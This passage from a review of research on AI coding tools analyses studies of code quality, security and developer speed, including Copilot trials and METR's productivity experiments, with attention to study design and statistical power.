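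These results count warnings in the whole codebase, so they don't measure defect density. SonarQube, the scanner, also raises false alarms. The estimates were larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's configuration had written at least 80% of the commits. One would expect this if Cursor caused the rise, but projects with heavy Cursor use may also have been growing fastest in other ways.

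He and colleagues found no significant differences in trend from six to two months before adoption. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it cannot rule out a rebuild or a burst of hiring that began in the same month as Cursor adoption. The study also could not measure developers' expertise.

Finding good comparison projects was also difficult. The matching model would give a randomly chosen adopter a higher probability of adoption than a randomly chosen non-adopter between 83% and 91% of the time, which He and colleagues regard as strong performance. It also means that most non-adopters looked rather different from adopters, so close matches were scarce.

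The result partly held up when the study was extended to other agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 401 projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent with 606 similar projects. Lines added rose by 77%, warnings by 18% and complexity by 35%. In a further 117 projects that had already used an AI code editor, lines added hardly changed, but complexity rose by 43%.

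The results for the second group suggest that agents make code more complex even when they don't increase output, but complexity in those projects was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. Agents can't have caused that early difference unless people had used them earlier without leaving a trace. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, although they found no sustained trend before adoption. The group also had only 73 comparison projects, so its 43% estimate deserves less confidence than the result for projects new to AI.

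He and colleagues fitted another model that took fuller account of how each Cursor project grew. In that model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. They conclude that much of the rise in warnings came from the larger amount of code. Discounting those warnings is fair if the extra code provided new features, but if Cursor used more code for the same features, the model has removed some of the harm that Cursor caused. The main model had also adjusted for lines of code, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of adjusting for growth. The later model also held constant the previous month's warnings or complexity, which can hide an effect that builds up gradually.

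### Defects at a carmaker

In *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied difference-in-differences to a closer measure of software quality, the internal defect records of a large Chinese carmaker that had adopted an assistant similar to Copilot. Adoption brought no statistically significant reduction in defect density, but the defects that occurred were more severe.

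The results also varied with how developers used the assistant. Chat was associated with higher defect density, and code completion as the developer types with lower density. Defects were more severe with both. Chat may produce worse code, for example because the developer describes the problem badly. The difference may also come from the tasks, since developers may turn to chat when they are stuck and accept completions when the next line is obvious.

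Task choice alone could produce this pattern. Suppose AI has no effect on defects, and that 4% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones are defective. If 40% of unassisted changes are hard, 10.4% of all unassisted changes will be defective. If 60% of chat changes and 20% of completion changes are hard, the defect rate will be 13.6% for chat and 7.2% for completion. Compared with unassisted work, chat will appear to raise the defect rate by 31% and completion to lower it by 31%. Comparing the company before and after adoption doesn't solve this, because developers choose between chat and completion for each task.

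The severity result could also reflect either an increase in severe defects or a decrease in minor ones. If completion prevents four of eight minor defects but neither of two severe ones, the severe share rises from 20% to 33% while the number of severe defects stays the same. That would be an improvement for users. This explanation would fit the findings for completion, but not those for chat, where defects were both more common and more severe. Counting severe defects per feature would show whether they had increased.

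### Why the designs disagree

| Study | What it compares | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| swatiahuja1 | Agent and human commits of similar size in the same repository | Odds of introducing a bug 0.57 times the human level for human-driven agents, 0.75 for bot agents |
| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | Merged agent and human pull requests | Similar or lower risk of introducing a bug |
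| *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* | Lines of agent and human code after merging | Bug fixes at roughly 1.5 times the human rate |
| He and colleagues | Projects before and after adopting Cursor, relative to similar projects | 30% more warnings, 42% higher complexity |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Projects before and after their first agent pull request, relative to similar projects | About 18% more warnings, 35–43% higher complexity |
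| Zhang and colleagues | Development at a carmaker before and after adopting an assistant | No significant reduction in defect density, but more severe defects |

Some of these results are compatible. The commit study estimates the risk from a change of a given size, while the Cursor study estimates the total number of warnings in a project. A project can have safer individual changes and still accumulate more warnings because it adds more code. Warnings are also not the same as bugs.

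The conflict between the 112,000-commit study and *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* is harder to explain, because both use later bug fixes as evidence. However, the commit study counts commits that introduced any bug, so a faulty commit counts once however many lines its repair changes. The other study counts every line that a bug fix changes or removes, including some that may not have been faulty. If human and agent code have equally many bugs, but a typical fix changes four lines of human code and six of agent code, the line-based rate will be 1.5 times as high for agents.

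The line-based study also found that when agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the rate of corrective work, including work by human developers, was higher the next month. This could mean that agents leave bugs for people to repair. It could also happen if teams use agents heavily to finish a release and then spend the following month on fixes, as they would have without agents.

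A study's result also depends on which projects and agents it samples. The maintenance burden of agent code varied widely among the 182 projects in the line-based study, and Rahman and Shihab found larger differences in code survival between agents than between agents and people. Suppose agent code needs 0.8 times as many bug fixes as human code in projects with careful review and 1.6 times as many in the rest. A study in which three-quarters of the projects had careful review would then find an average ratio of 1.0, and a study in which one-quarter did would find 1.4, even if both measured everything correctly.

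## Randomised trials that measure code quality

Random assignment removes, on average, the differences in developers and tasks that distort observational studies. Trials use short exercises that volunteers may finish in an afternoon, so they score the code with tests, reviewers or scanners rather than waiting years for users to report bugs. Many participants are students, and the tools are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

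Dropouts can also undo part of the randomisation. A weak programmer might give up without AI but finish with it. The AI group then keeps weak programmers whom the other group loses, and its average code looks worse even if AI helped everyone. In the four trials below that compared finished code, between 13% and 67% of the people enrolled contributed nothing usable.

### Two early security experiments

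Two trials from 2022 asked whether AI assistants make code less secure, and they reached different conclusions.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, 85% of them students, up to two hours to work on short programming tasks related to security. They randomly assigned 33 participants to have an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The other 14 worked without one, and everyone could search the web.

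| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, the assistant often wrote code that put the user's text directly into the database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. Twelve of the 33 people with AI submitted code with this weakness, compared with one of the 14 without AI.

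After adjustment for experience and security training, the overall odds of a secure answer with AI were about 0.53 times the odds without it (95% interval about 0.28 to 1.02), which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the adjusted analysis of individual tasks, AI had a significant effect only on the encryption task, and that effect was no longer significant after correction for testing five tasks.

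Participants with AI also rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. In the file task, those with insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust score of 4.0, while those with secure answers gave it 1.5. Developers who wrongly believe their code is secure have less reason to check it, so they might find a smaller share of these faults in a real project.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found that AI suggestions had little effect on security. They gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Half the students received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 submitted code, 29 in each group. Three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading the programs together, without knowing which group each came from.

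The team tested whether the AI group's rate of security bugs was at most 10% higher than the other group's, rather than whether the rates differed at all. This is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. The AI group passed it for severe bugs. The AI group also wrote 13% more lines, so an equal number of bugs per line would have meant 13% more bugs per program. The team therefore counted bugs per function as well.

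In the AI group, 63% of the bugs were in code people had written themselves and 36% in suggestions they had accepted. These shares alone don't show which code was safer. If people had written 80% of the lines, their own code would have had fewer bugs per line than the suggestions.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Four of the five tasks in Perry and colleagues' experiment depended on knowing a particular security rule, such as how to stop someone from injecting database commands, and the assistant's code often broke that rule. Only their C task, the one most like the other experiment's shopping-list task, showed no sign of harm.

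Both experiments tested models that only completed short pieces of code, so neither result gives a fault rate for today's agents. The weakness may persist, though, since Veracode found that the share of AI code passing its security tests had barely changed in a year.

### GitHub's trial of Copilot

In 2024, GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran a larger trial that measured several aspects of code quality. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and asked them to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews. It randomly gave some of them Copilot and had the others work without AI. It received valid code from 104 developers in the Copilot group and 98 in the group without AI.

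The developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten of the trial's tests. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Research Claims Code Quality Gains in Addition to Productivity* (2024) gives the original figure of 56%, which GitHub lowered after it removed an invalid submission.

Other participants then reviewed the code without knowing who had used Copilot. They found one "code error" per 18.2 lines of Copilot code and one per 16.0 lines of code written without Copilot. GitHub defined these errors as problems such as unclear names, long lines and missing documentation, and excluded anything that stopped the code from working. The reviewers rated the Copilot code 2.5% to 4.2% higher for qualities such as readability and reliability, and were 5% more likely to approve it.

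Computing's *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?* reports criticism from Dan Cîmpianu, a developer who says he is against the hype around AI. He objected that the task was simple and probably common in Copilot's training data, that the errors were mostly about style, and that participants had reviewed one another's work. He also noticed that GitHub reports only 1,293 reviews, although it says that at least ten people reviewed each submission, which would require at least 2,020.

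The objection about style is right, but it doesn't affect the test results, because the tests checked whether the code worked. The task was simple, which doesn't invalidate the results but does limit them to routine work that was probably common in the assistant's training data.

GitHub describes the reviewers as "the 25 developers" whose code passed all ten tests, but they were probably only some of those who passed. If only 25 people had passed, the reported advantage would amount to about 15 with Copilot and 10 without. A gap at least that large would arise by chance in roughly a quarter of such trials, so GitHub could not have obtained its p-value of less than 0.01.

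### Handing the code to another developer

The security and Copilot trials assessed code as submitted. *Echoes of AI* tested how maintainable code was by having other developers change it later. It collected 151 solutions, 95% of them from professional developers, between October 2024 and January 2025. The developers worked on a Java recipe website with about 2,500 lines of code.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to the site and produced 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random, written by someone they didn't know. Forty received code written with AI and 35 received code written without it. They then extended the recipe search to account for cost, and none of them were allowed to use AI.

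| Outcome of the second phase | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines run by tests | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Average rating of own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

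CodeHealth is a score that falls when code contains patterns that make it hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. The study's lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates CodeHealth.

None of the differences was statistically significant. However, a separate Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an explicit starting assumption about the likely effect, found that CodeHealth after the second phase was 0.10 points higher (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19) when a habitual AI user had written the first version with AI. The first developer's Java skill made a larger difference, 0.16 points between advanced and beginner.

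The same analysis gave a 76% probability that code habitual users wrote with AI was quicker to extend. With a pessimistic starting assumption, this probability fell below 40%, so the data were too weak to settle the question.

The trial randomised only the second phase, when it assigned code to the second group of developers. In the first phase, developers mostly used AI if they already preferred to. The AI users included more Java beginners and fewer advanced Java programmers than the non-users. The analysis adjusted for Java skill and AI habits but couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how careful people were. The trial is therefore a fair test of whether the two sets of code differed, but AI's role in any difference remains uncertain.

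Even so, this design measures maintainability more directly than counts of scanner warnings or rewritten lines do, because a person has to understand the code and change it. Under this design, extra lines count against AI code only if they slow the next developer down.

The trial's main weakness is its small sample. The researchers had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase, but two-thirds of those they assigned never submitted a working solution. With the 75 who remained, the trial could reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.66 standard deviations or more. The interval for completion time runs from about 52% faster to 22% slower relative to the control group's median, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI code slows the next developer down.

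The times were rough because nearly half of the participants took breaks or worked in several sessions, and many of them estimated their hours afterwards. The 75 developers also built on only 51 different solutions, so their results were not entirely independent.

Second-phase developers made an overly complex piece of code worse in 55% of cases when they started from AI code and in 31% when they started from code written without AI. However, the study compared 18 kinds of change, so about one would look significant by chance. Another problem, passing around too many bare numbers and strings, appeared more often in the group that started from code written without AI.

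The median AI user added fewer lines of code than the median developer without AI, 123 compared with 166. But four AI solutions added more than 2,000 lines each, including one that added 10,788, while the largest solution without AI added 660. Such large additions may do little harm in a small exercise that ends after one more change, but developers would have to work around them for years in a company's codebase.

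The trial also excluded code that failed the acceptance tests, so it provides little evidence about correctness, and it did not examine security. Participants mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none gave the whole task to an autonomous agent.

### What the developer understands

AI-assisted code can be as good as unassisted code when it merges and still cause more defects later if its author doesn't understand it. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin reported a randomised trial for Anthropic in which 52 developers worked with an unfamiliar library. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it, and AI did not make them significantly faster.

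Developers who worked without AI scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than those who used it, so about 77% of them would score above the average AI user. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the loss of understanding could be slight or very large.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that people who used AI to engage with the material tended to keep their understanding, while those who delegated the work to it tended to score worse. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who were already struggling may have delegated more.

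A developer who learned a date library by asking AI for working code may not know that one of its functions drops the time zone. The first version of the refund rule can still be correct if the AI chose another function. But when the developer adds a rule for late arrivals months later, they may use the function that drops the time zone and miss the mistake when reviewing the change.

For example, suppose a feature contains one fault when it merges, with or without AI, and its author then makes ten further changes. If each change has a 5% chance of adding a fault when the author understands the code well and an 8% chance otherwise, the expected totals are 1.5 and 1.8 faults. A trial that ended at the merge would show no difference, although the AI version would later have 20% more faults.

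*Echoes of AI* couldn't detect this cost either, because the second developers started with no knowledge of the code in both groups.

The trial by Shen and Tamkin measured understanding and did not track later defects, so the last step of this argument is a plausible guess. AI assistance also doesn't always reduce understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, by Contractor and Reyes, reports a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked it to explain concepts. But in trials with 1,222 participants in total, Liu and colleagues found that assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The size of the problem for a software team also depends on how often its developers have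 to judge or repair code without AI that can do it for them.

### Experiments with coding agents

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned developers to work with or without a current coding agent and then counted the defects that followed. The closest experiments from 2026 are controlled tests in which agents do the programming.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) resembles *Echoes of AI*, but an agent takes the place of the second developer. Its framework, CodeThread, takes a task that both a human and an agent have completed and has an agent make a further change to each version. In one example, both versions passed the tests for the first task, but after the further change only the version built on human code passed. The study concludes that agents' code creates extra maintenance work, which grows as others reuse and extend the code.

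CodeThread's result is a warning about a kind of AI use that *Echoes of AI* hardly covered, but the comparison may favour the human code. Its tasks come from software engineering benchmarks, where the human solutions are usually pull requests that projects have already reviewed and merged. If the agent's code was not reviewed in the same way, review could explain part of the gap.

Untidy code may also make agents do more work without making them fail. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents 33 tasks across six pairs of codebases, with a cleaner and a messier version in each pair. The agents were about equally likely to complete the tasks in both versions, but they reopened already edited files about a third less often in the cleaner ones. Test results alone would not have shown this difference. With only 33 tasks, the study could have missed a modest difference in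 completion rates.

### How many changes a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two defect rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of changes needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. If 5% of changes are defective without AI and 4% with it, each group needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 6,700 changes. Cutting defects by a fifth would matter to any software company, but a trial would need more than 13,000 changes in total to detect it reliably.

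The trials were much smaller:

| Trial | AI tools | People with AI / without AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex | 33 / 14 | Security of short answers |
| Sandoval and colleagues | A smaller Codex model | 29 / 29 | Security bugs in one C program |
| GitHub | Copilot | 104 / 98 | Tests passed and reviewers' ratings |
| *Echoes of AI* | Mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor | 40 / 35, by the origin of the code they received | Time, code quality and test coverage after a further change |
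| Shen and Tamkin | An AI assistant | 52 in total | Understanding of a new library |

These trials measured outcomes other than a 5% defect rate, and detecting differences in scores or times takes fewer participants than detecting differences in rare events. But if AI cut the defect rate from 5% to 4%, a trial of GitHub's size with one change per person would have about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with 5% if AI had no effect. With 100 changes per group, AI would have to raise the defect rate from 5% to about 17% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

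A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that quality is equal. If a trial finds five defective changes in each group of 100, the 95% interval for the difference is about six percentage points either way, so the true rate with AI could be more than double the rate without it.

Small trials that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate it. If 5 of 100 changes are defective in the group without AI, at least 13 of 100 must be defective in the AI group for the difference to count as significant. If the true increase were one or two percentage points, any trial of this size that reported a significant increase would overstate it several times over. The large effects in the experiments by Perry's team and by Shen and Tamkin may be partly inflated in this way.

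Collecting many changes from a few developers doesn't fully solve the problem, because changes by the same person tend to be similar. For example, 100 developers contributing 135 changes each would give roughly the required total. But if developers are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and the correlation between one developer's changes is only 0.01, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 134 × 0.01 = 2.34, so the trial needs about 234 developers. Randomising each task instead, so that every developer works both with and without AI, avoids most of this increase.

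Showing that quality is equal takes even more data than finding a difference. Researchers first have to choose the largest increase in defects they would tolerate, which Sandoval's team set at 10%. The team could test that limit with 58 people because it counted bugs in whole programs, which gives more information per person than recording whether one change was defective. If 5% of changes are defective both with and without AI, a trial would need about 30,000 changes per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 5.5%.

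## Randomised trials that measure speed

Trials need far less data to measure speed than quality, because every finished task gives a completion time but few reveal a defect. If times vary as much as they did in the Google trial below, a study needs about 150 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving from AI. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in the defect rate from 5% to 4%, it needs thousands. However, times are comparable only if both groups do the same work to the same standard, and a developer who finishes early may have left faults for someone else to repair.

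Percentages can also be ambiguous, because "50% faster" could mean half the time or one and a half times the work per hour. A speed factor, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, avoids this. A tool that halves the time has a factor of 2, and one that slows people down has a factor below 1.

### Trials of early assistants

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers in mid-2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript and paid them more the sooner they finished. They gave GitHub Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. In each group 35 people finished, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is 55.8% less time, or 2.26 times the speed, though the paper calls it 55.8% faster. The 95% interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or about 1.3 to 9 times the speed.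 Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

AI saved Google's engineers less time on a task closer to their normal work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 engineers to add a logging service to ten existing files and make all the tests pass. Those with Google's AI features took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. Adjusted for seniority and other differences between the engineers, AI users needed 21% less time, a speed-up factor of 1.27. The confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result was not statistically significant. With 48 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only savings of about a third or more.

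*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work instead of a set task. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which developers got Copilot first. Among 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week (95% interval about 6% to 46%). The estimates for the three companies ranged from 18% to 54%, and only Microsoft's, at 27%, was statistically significant on its own.

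Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on users from the difference between invited and uninvited developers. For example, if 40% of invited developers take up the tool and the invited group as a whole completes 10% more work than the uninvited group, the estimated effect on users is 10%/0.4 = 25%.

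If each pull request contained the same amount of work, 26% more of them would imply a speed factor of 1.26, almost the same as Google's. But developers may have split their work into smaller pieces or spent more of the week coding. Commits rose by only 14%, which was not statistically significant. Quality may also have changed. Microsoft's reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests from Copilot users, while at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to compile the code) that succeeded fell by 17%.

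Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot. METR later had the same problem on a larger scale.

### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) combined real work with a fixed definition of each task. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting code.

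Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split any that would take more than about two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they chose their own tools, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use none. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin toss, they couldn't appear more productive by dividing one task into two pull requests.

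METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens. They reported how long each task took, including any changes after review. The reported times therefore included fixing mistakes the tool caused if a reviewer caught them, but not if they surfaced after the merge.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. On average, the tasks with AI took 34% longer, but their developers had also expected them to be slightly harder. METR corrected for this with the model

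log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(predicted time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. After this correction, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), a speed factor of 0.84.

The developers had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, and after the study they believed it had saved 20%. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, but the developer would remember it as taking 80. Their belief corresponds to a speed factor of 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured one. Outside experts were further off, as the 34 economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

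The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but not whether AI had helped. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6. The freelancers in the Copilot trial underestimated their gain, putting it at 35%, so people do not always overestimate AI.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and may have kept using it when it wasn't helping. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex, the AI was often unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as which odd-looking lines long-time users still depend on.

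Developers lost time on unreliable suggestions even when they rejected them. They accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and solving the problem by hand. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but this did not make up for the time they lost.

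High standards probably contributed too. One participant, who maintains a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser, later wrote that the agent kept ignoring the style of the existing tests, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. After careful prompting, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go badly wrong. METR had found the same weakness when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone on similar projects. Style would hardly have mattered in a throwaway project, but the maintainer had to check everything in a codebase of a million lines. The participant added that AI made repetitive tasks more fun but probably no faster.

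A common objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Willison (2025) pointed out in a blog post that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and argued that such tools take much longer to master than people expect. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI.

The data give this objection little support. A second developer later told METR that they had also had more than 100 hours of experience, and AI had slowed them down. Adding their tasks reduced the apparent gain among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. The developers also showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. In a reply that Willison quotes, Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, noted that earlier trials had found gains among people with similar or less experience with their tools. The freelancers in the Copilot trial, for example,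 had only watched a one-minute video. But an agent probably takes more skill to use than a tool that completes lines, and a trial with two experienced users can't show what hundreds of hours of practice would do.

Rush also noted that developers who rely on AI for years may become slower without it, which would raise the measured speed factor even if they were no faster with AI than before. If a task still takes 80 minutes with AI, but a developer's unaided time rises from 100 minutes to 120, the speed factor rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

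Several possible measurement errors had little effect. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% measured by the developers' own reports. Developers failed to finish 7 tasks assigned to be done without AI and 6 assigned to the AI condition. These were too few and too evenly split to explain the result. Chance is harder to rule out, because the interval barely excludes zero and a method that also allowed for the random choice of developers gave a somewhat wider one.

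The trial is therefore good evidence that, on familiar code with high standards, early-2025 tools did not deliver the large speed gains people expected. It is weaker evidence that they slowed developers down, and it doesn't show how the tools affected beginners, new projects or the average programmer.

### The 2026 follow-up and its minus signs

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They contributed more than 800 tasks. By then, many open-source developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

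| Developers | Change in task time with AI (95% interval) | Speed factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning for the follow-up | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new in the follow-up | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

METR's wording is easy to misread. METR reports the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus 1, so a negative number means that developers took less time with AI. Yet it describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which in ordinary English would be a slowdown. The equivalent speed factor is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the reported change, or 1/(1 − 0.18) = 1.22.

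*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". The estimate had moved from 19% more time to 18% less, so the description seems to overlook the change of sign. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes the opposite mistake in posts claiming that the new research had shown an 18% productivity boost. Even if the estimate were reliable, 18% less time would allow 22% more work per hour.

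Neither result from the follow-up rules out a speed factor of 1. Better AI may not explain all of the improvement among returning developers, because six of the original 16 did not return and the others may have chosen different tasks.

### How METR lost its control group

A trial that compares work with and without AI needs people willing to work without it. One developer in the 2025 trial had already said they probably wouldn't join another, because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work. By the follow-up, this attitude was much more common. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown.

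Some developers refused to take part in the trial. Those who expect the most from AI are more likely to refuse, because they have the most to lose if they are randomly assigned to work without it. Lower pay probably made this worse, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50.

In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

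Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI. AI cuts 80 of them to 1.9 hours and the other 20 to 0.4 hours:

| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 200 | 160 | 1.25 |
| Without 10 of the high-gain tasks | 180 | 156 | 1.15 |
| Without all 20 high-gain tasks | 160 | 152 | 1.05 |

If the developers withhold all 20 high-gain tasks, the trial finds that AI saves 5% of the time when it really saves 20%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it makes the two groups alike only among the tasks that developers submit. The error would be larger with METR's model, because it averages proportional changes instead of adding up hours. It would estimate a 30% time saving on all 100 tasks, but still 5% without the high-gain tasks.

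When AI finishes a 20-hour task in 2 hours, it saves 18 hours of work only if the developer would otherwise have done the task by hand. If not, AI has added whatever the result is worth, which may be much less than 18 hours of a programmer's time.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of these tasks would take 1 hour without AI and half would take 5, and AI halves both times. The average is then 3 hours without AI and 1.5 with it, a speedup of 2 times. If developers abandon three in every five of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for the tasks they finish without it falls to about 2.1 hours, and the measured speedup falls to 1.4 times. METR's adjustment for predicted time corrects this only if developers foresaw which tasks would be long.

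Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer might spend 10 minutes giving instructions, work on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. They could reasonably report 20 minutes or 60. If the task would have taken 40 minutes by hand, the speed factor is 2 by the first count and 0.67 by the second. METR regards the times from developers who ran several agents at once as unreliable, and this error could make the estimate too high or too low.

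Finally, some developers told METR that code quality, documentation or the number of tests differed depending on whether they had used AI. The trial understates the gain from AI if developers wrote more tests when using it, and overstates the gain if they submitted worse code. Suppose a change takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, but the AI version is 20 percentage points more likely to need an hour of repairs later. The expected total with AI is 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 minutes, so the speed factor is 1.09 instead of 1.25.

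METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, because it judged the refusals and withheld tasks to be the most serious problems, and both make the measured speedup too small. It also believes, from conversations with participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, which is plausible given how much the tools had improved. However, treating the estimates as a lower bound assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most, and METR's first trial showed that they can badly misjudge AI's effect.

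### Did the expected gains appear?

METR published the data, so outsiders could test this assumption on the tasks that developers did submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI helps, which supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have shown larger gains.

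TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% time saving. To see how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of all developers and tasks were missing from the sample and that the missing ones resembled those in the sample with the largest gains. This gave an overall time saving of about 20%, or a speed factor of 1.25.

TFD presents this as a rough exercise, not a correction, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. The analysis gives no confidence intervals, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be due to chance. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger gap. The threshold also favours long tasks. A 10-hour task that a developer expects to finish in 9 hours with AI counts as high-gain, but a 50-minute task they expect to finish in 5 minutes does not.

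The calculation that gives 20% assumes that the withheld tasks resemble the best ones in the sample, but the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of the time on them. The true saving could be much larger than 20% if such tasks are common, or smaller if developers were as overoptimistic about the withheld tasks as they had been in early 2025.

### Other ways to run the experiment

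METR listed six alternatives, and each reduces some of these problems at a cost.

| Design | What it improves | What it makes worse or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse, withhold tasks or give up | Costs more, and a few days of work may not be typical |
| The same set task for everyone | Nobody can withhold tasks, and researchers can judge all results by one standard | One task can't represent a developer's job |
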